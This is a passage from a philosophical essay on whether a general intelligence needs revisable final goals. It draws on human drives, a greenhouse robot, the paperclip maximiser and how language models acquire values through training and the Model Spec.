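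A system trained for one goal has that goal spread through its habits instead of stored in a separate place. It is like a courier who has practised the same daily delivery until it takes no thought. This courier is quicker than one who plans every journey from a map of the whole city, and needs to know only a few streets, but most of that practice will be wasted if the depot moves.

*Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes being able to build a machine for any goal from building one machine that can switch between goals while it runs, and its argument concerns only switching. The paperclip maximiser never has to switch goals, so the argument doesn't count against it. If anything, the maximiser would be easier to build than a machine that can switch. The argument is a problem for the earlier suggestion, made in response to Taylor's definition, that one could measure a machine's ability by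 replacing its goal. In a system like the second courier, replacing the goal would also remove much of the ability.

After very broad training, a language model can switch tasks so easily that a user can move it from chemistry to contract law with one sentence. That makes language models close to goal-complete, but it doesn't show that anybody could replace their underlying values as easily.

### People as a test

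People start life with drives they did not choose, such as hunger and a dislike of pain. These are hard to remove, but people can override them. Hunger strikers refuse food for weeks, and some monks and nuns remain celibate for life.

Overriding a drive may not amount to revising it. A hunger striker may want food more on the twentieth day than on the first, but she keeps refusing it because her commitment to her cause is stronger. The greenhouse robot also overrides a drive when it goes to charge its battery instead of watering a dry seedling, and we wouldn't normally say that it had revised its values. But a programmer fixed the robot's order of priorities, whereas the hunger striker took up her cause during her life and may later decide that it isn't worth starving for.

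Some people also come to want something new for its own sake. Bostrom mentions a person who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to love it when it arrives. Häggström thinks much of this flexibility arises because people are confused about their final goals and try out different ones. Totschnig accepts that this is sometimes true, but says people also change direction because they change their minds about what is valuable. Both surely happen. It's hard to tell in a particular case whether a final goal has changed, since the new parent, for example, may be following the age-old drive to reproduce.

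Human values are therefore fixed only in a weak sense. The drives persist, but their influence on a person varies, and they compete with values the person has acquired. If this counts as having fixed values, then people prove that a general intelligence can have them. Otherwise, people show at most that a general intelligence can exist without them.

Suppose an injury leaves a mathematician unable to change her final values, so that she will always love her children, mathematics and fair play. She can still prove theorems, learn Portuguese, change her vote and abandon a failing research project. The injury wouldn't affect her results on any of the tests of ability in the earlier sections. She has lost a kind of freedom, and if one of her values is bad, she is stuck with it, but she doesn't seem any less intelligent.

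An injury that fixed a person's final goals would make her less intelligent if it also prevented her from following any argument against them, because she would then misjudge evidence. If it fixed her instrumental goals too, she could hardly adapt her plans when circumstances changed. So a general intelligence needs to be able to revise its beliefs and plans, and probably to understand criticism of its final goals. It can do all this without being able to replace those goals.

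Totschnig quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's suggestion that agents may become more inclined to change their goals as they become more intelligent. Even if this tendency is real, it doesn't follow that an agent that kept its goals would be less intelligent.

### How current models get their values

A language model acquires its values through training, not from rules written into its code. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, from which it learns, among other things, how many different kinds of people talk and behave. They then show it examples of good answers and score its own attempts. A training program adjusts the model's billions of internal settings to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. After training, no single setting corresponds to a value such as honesty.

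The developers have to decide which behaviour to reward. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior". The version OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* covers how a model should balance users' freedom against the risk of helping somebody do harm. It also endorses intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should let people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. The model should be "warm, empathetic, and helpful" by default, and the document includes guidance on adapting that manner.

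The greenhouse robot follows its programmer's "30%" threshold exactly. A word such as "empathetic" affects a model much less directly, through what its developers reward in training, and the model may learn something slightly different from what they meant. But training can also produce sensible behaviour in cases nobody listed. For example, a model may well judge correctly when it is kind to criticise a friend's wedding speech without having a rule for it.

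Helpfulness is also an unusual fixed value because it can stay the same while the model's goals change with every user, as with Shah's helpful assistant.

A current model can write a perceptive criticism of the Model Spec when asked. Doing so doesn't normally alter its internal settings, so its next conversation starts from the same values. A persistent user can sometimes argue a model into behaving differently for a while, but lasting changes usually come when its developers retrain it. Müller and Cannon expected a mind that could think about its goals to be able to revise them, but these systems have the first ability without the second. They could reply that the models are not yet general intelligences, or that they only imitate reflection. But if a machine can state the arguments against its values, assess them and answer objections, it is hard to say what further *intellectual* ability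 it lacks.

### What "hard-coded" leaves unclear

People who call a machine's values "hard-coded" may mean that somebody else chose them, that they are written in the program, or that the machine can't change them. These often go together in simple machines, but not in general.

| Case | Did the agent choose its original values? | Are they written in its code? | Can it change them lastingly by itself? |
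|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse robot | No | Yes | No |
| Paperclip maximiser, as usually imagined | No | Yes | Perhaps, but it rarely has a reason to |
| Current language model | No | No | Not normally, but its developers can |
| Person | No | No | To some extent |

The complaint that a machine's values came from somebody else applies to every row, including the last. The complaint that a few lines of code can't capture something like kindness is a good one against the robot, but not against a language model, whose values are built in without being hard-coded. Even a hard-coded value need not be fixed. If the programmer let the greenhouse robot edit its own program, the robot could delete "keep the seedlings moist."
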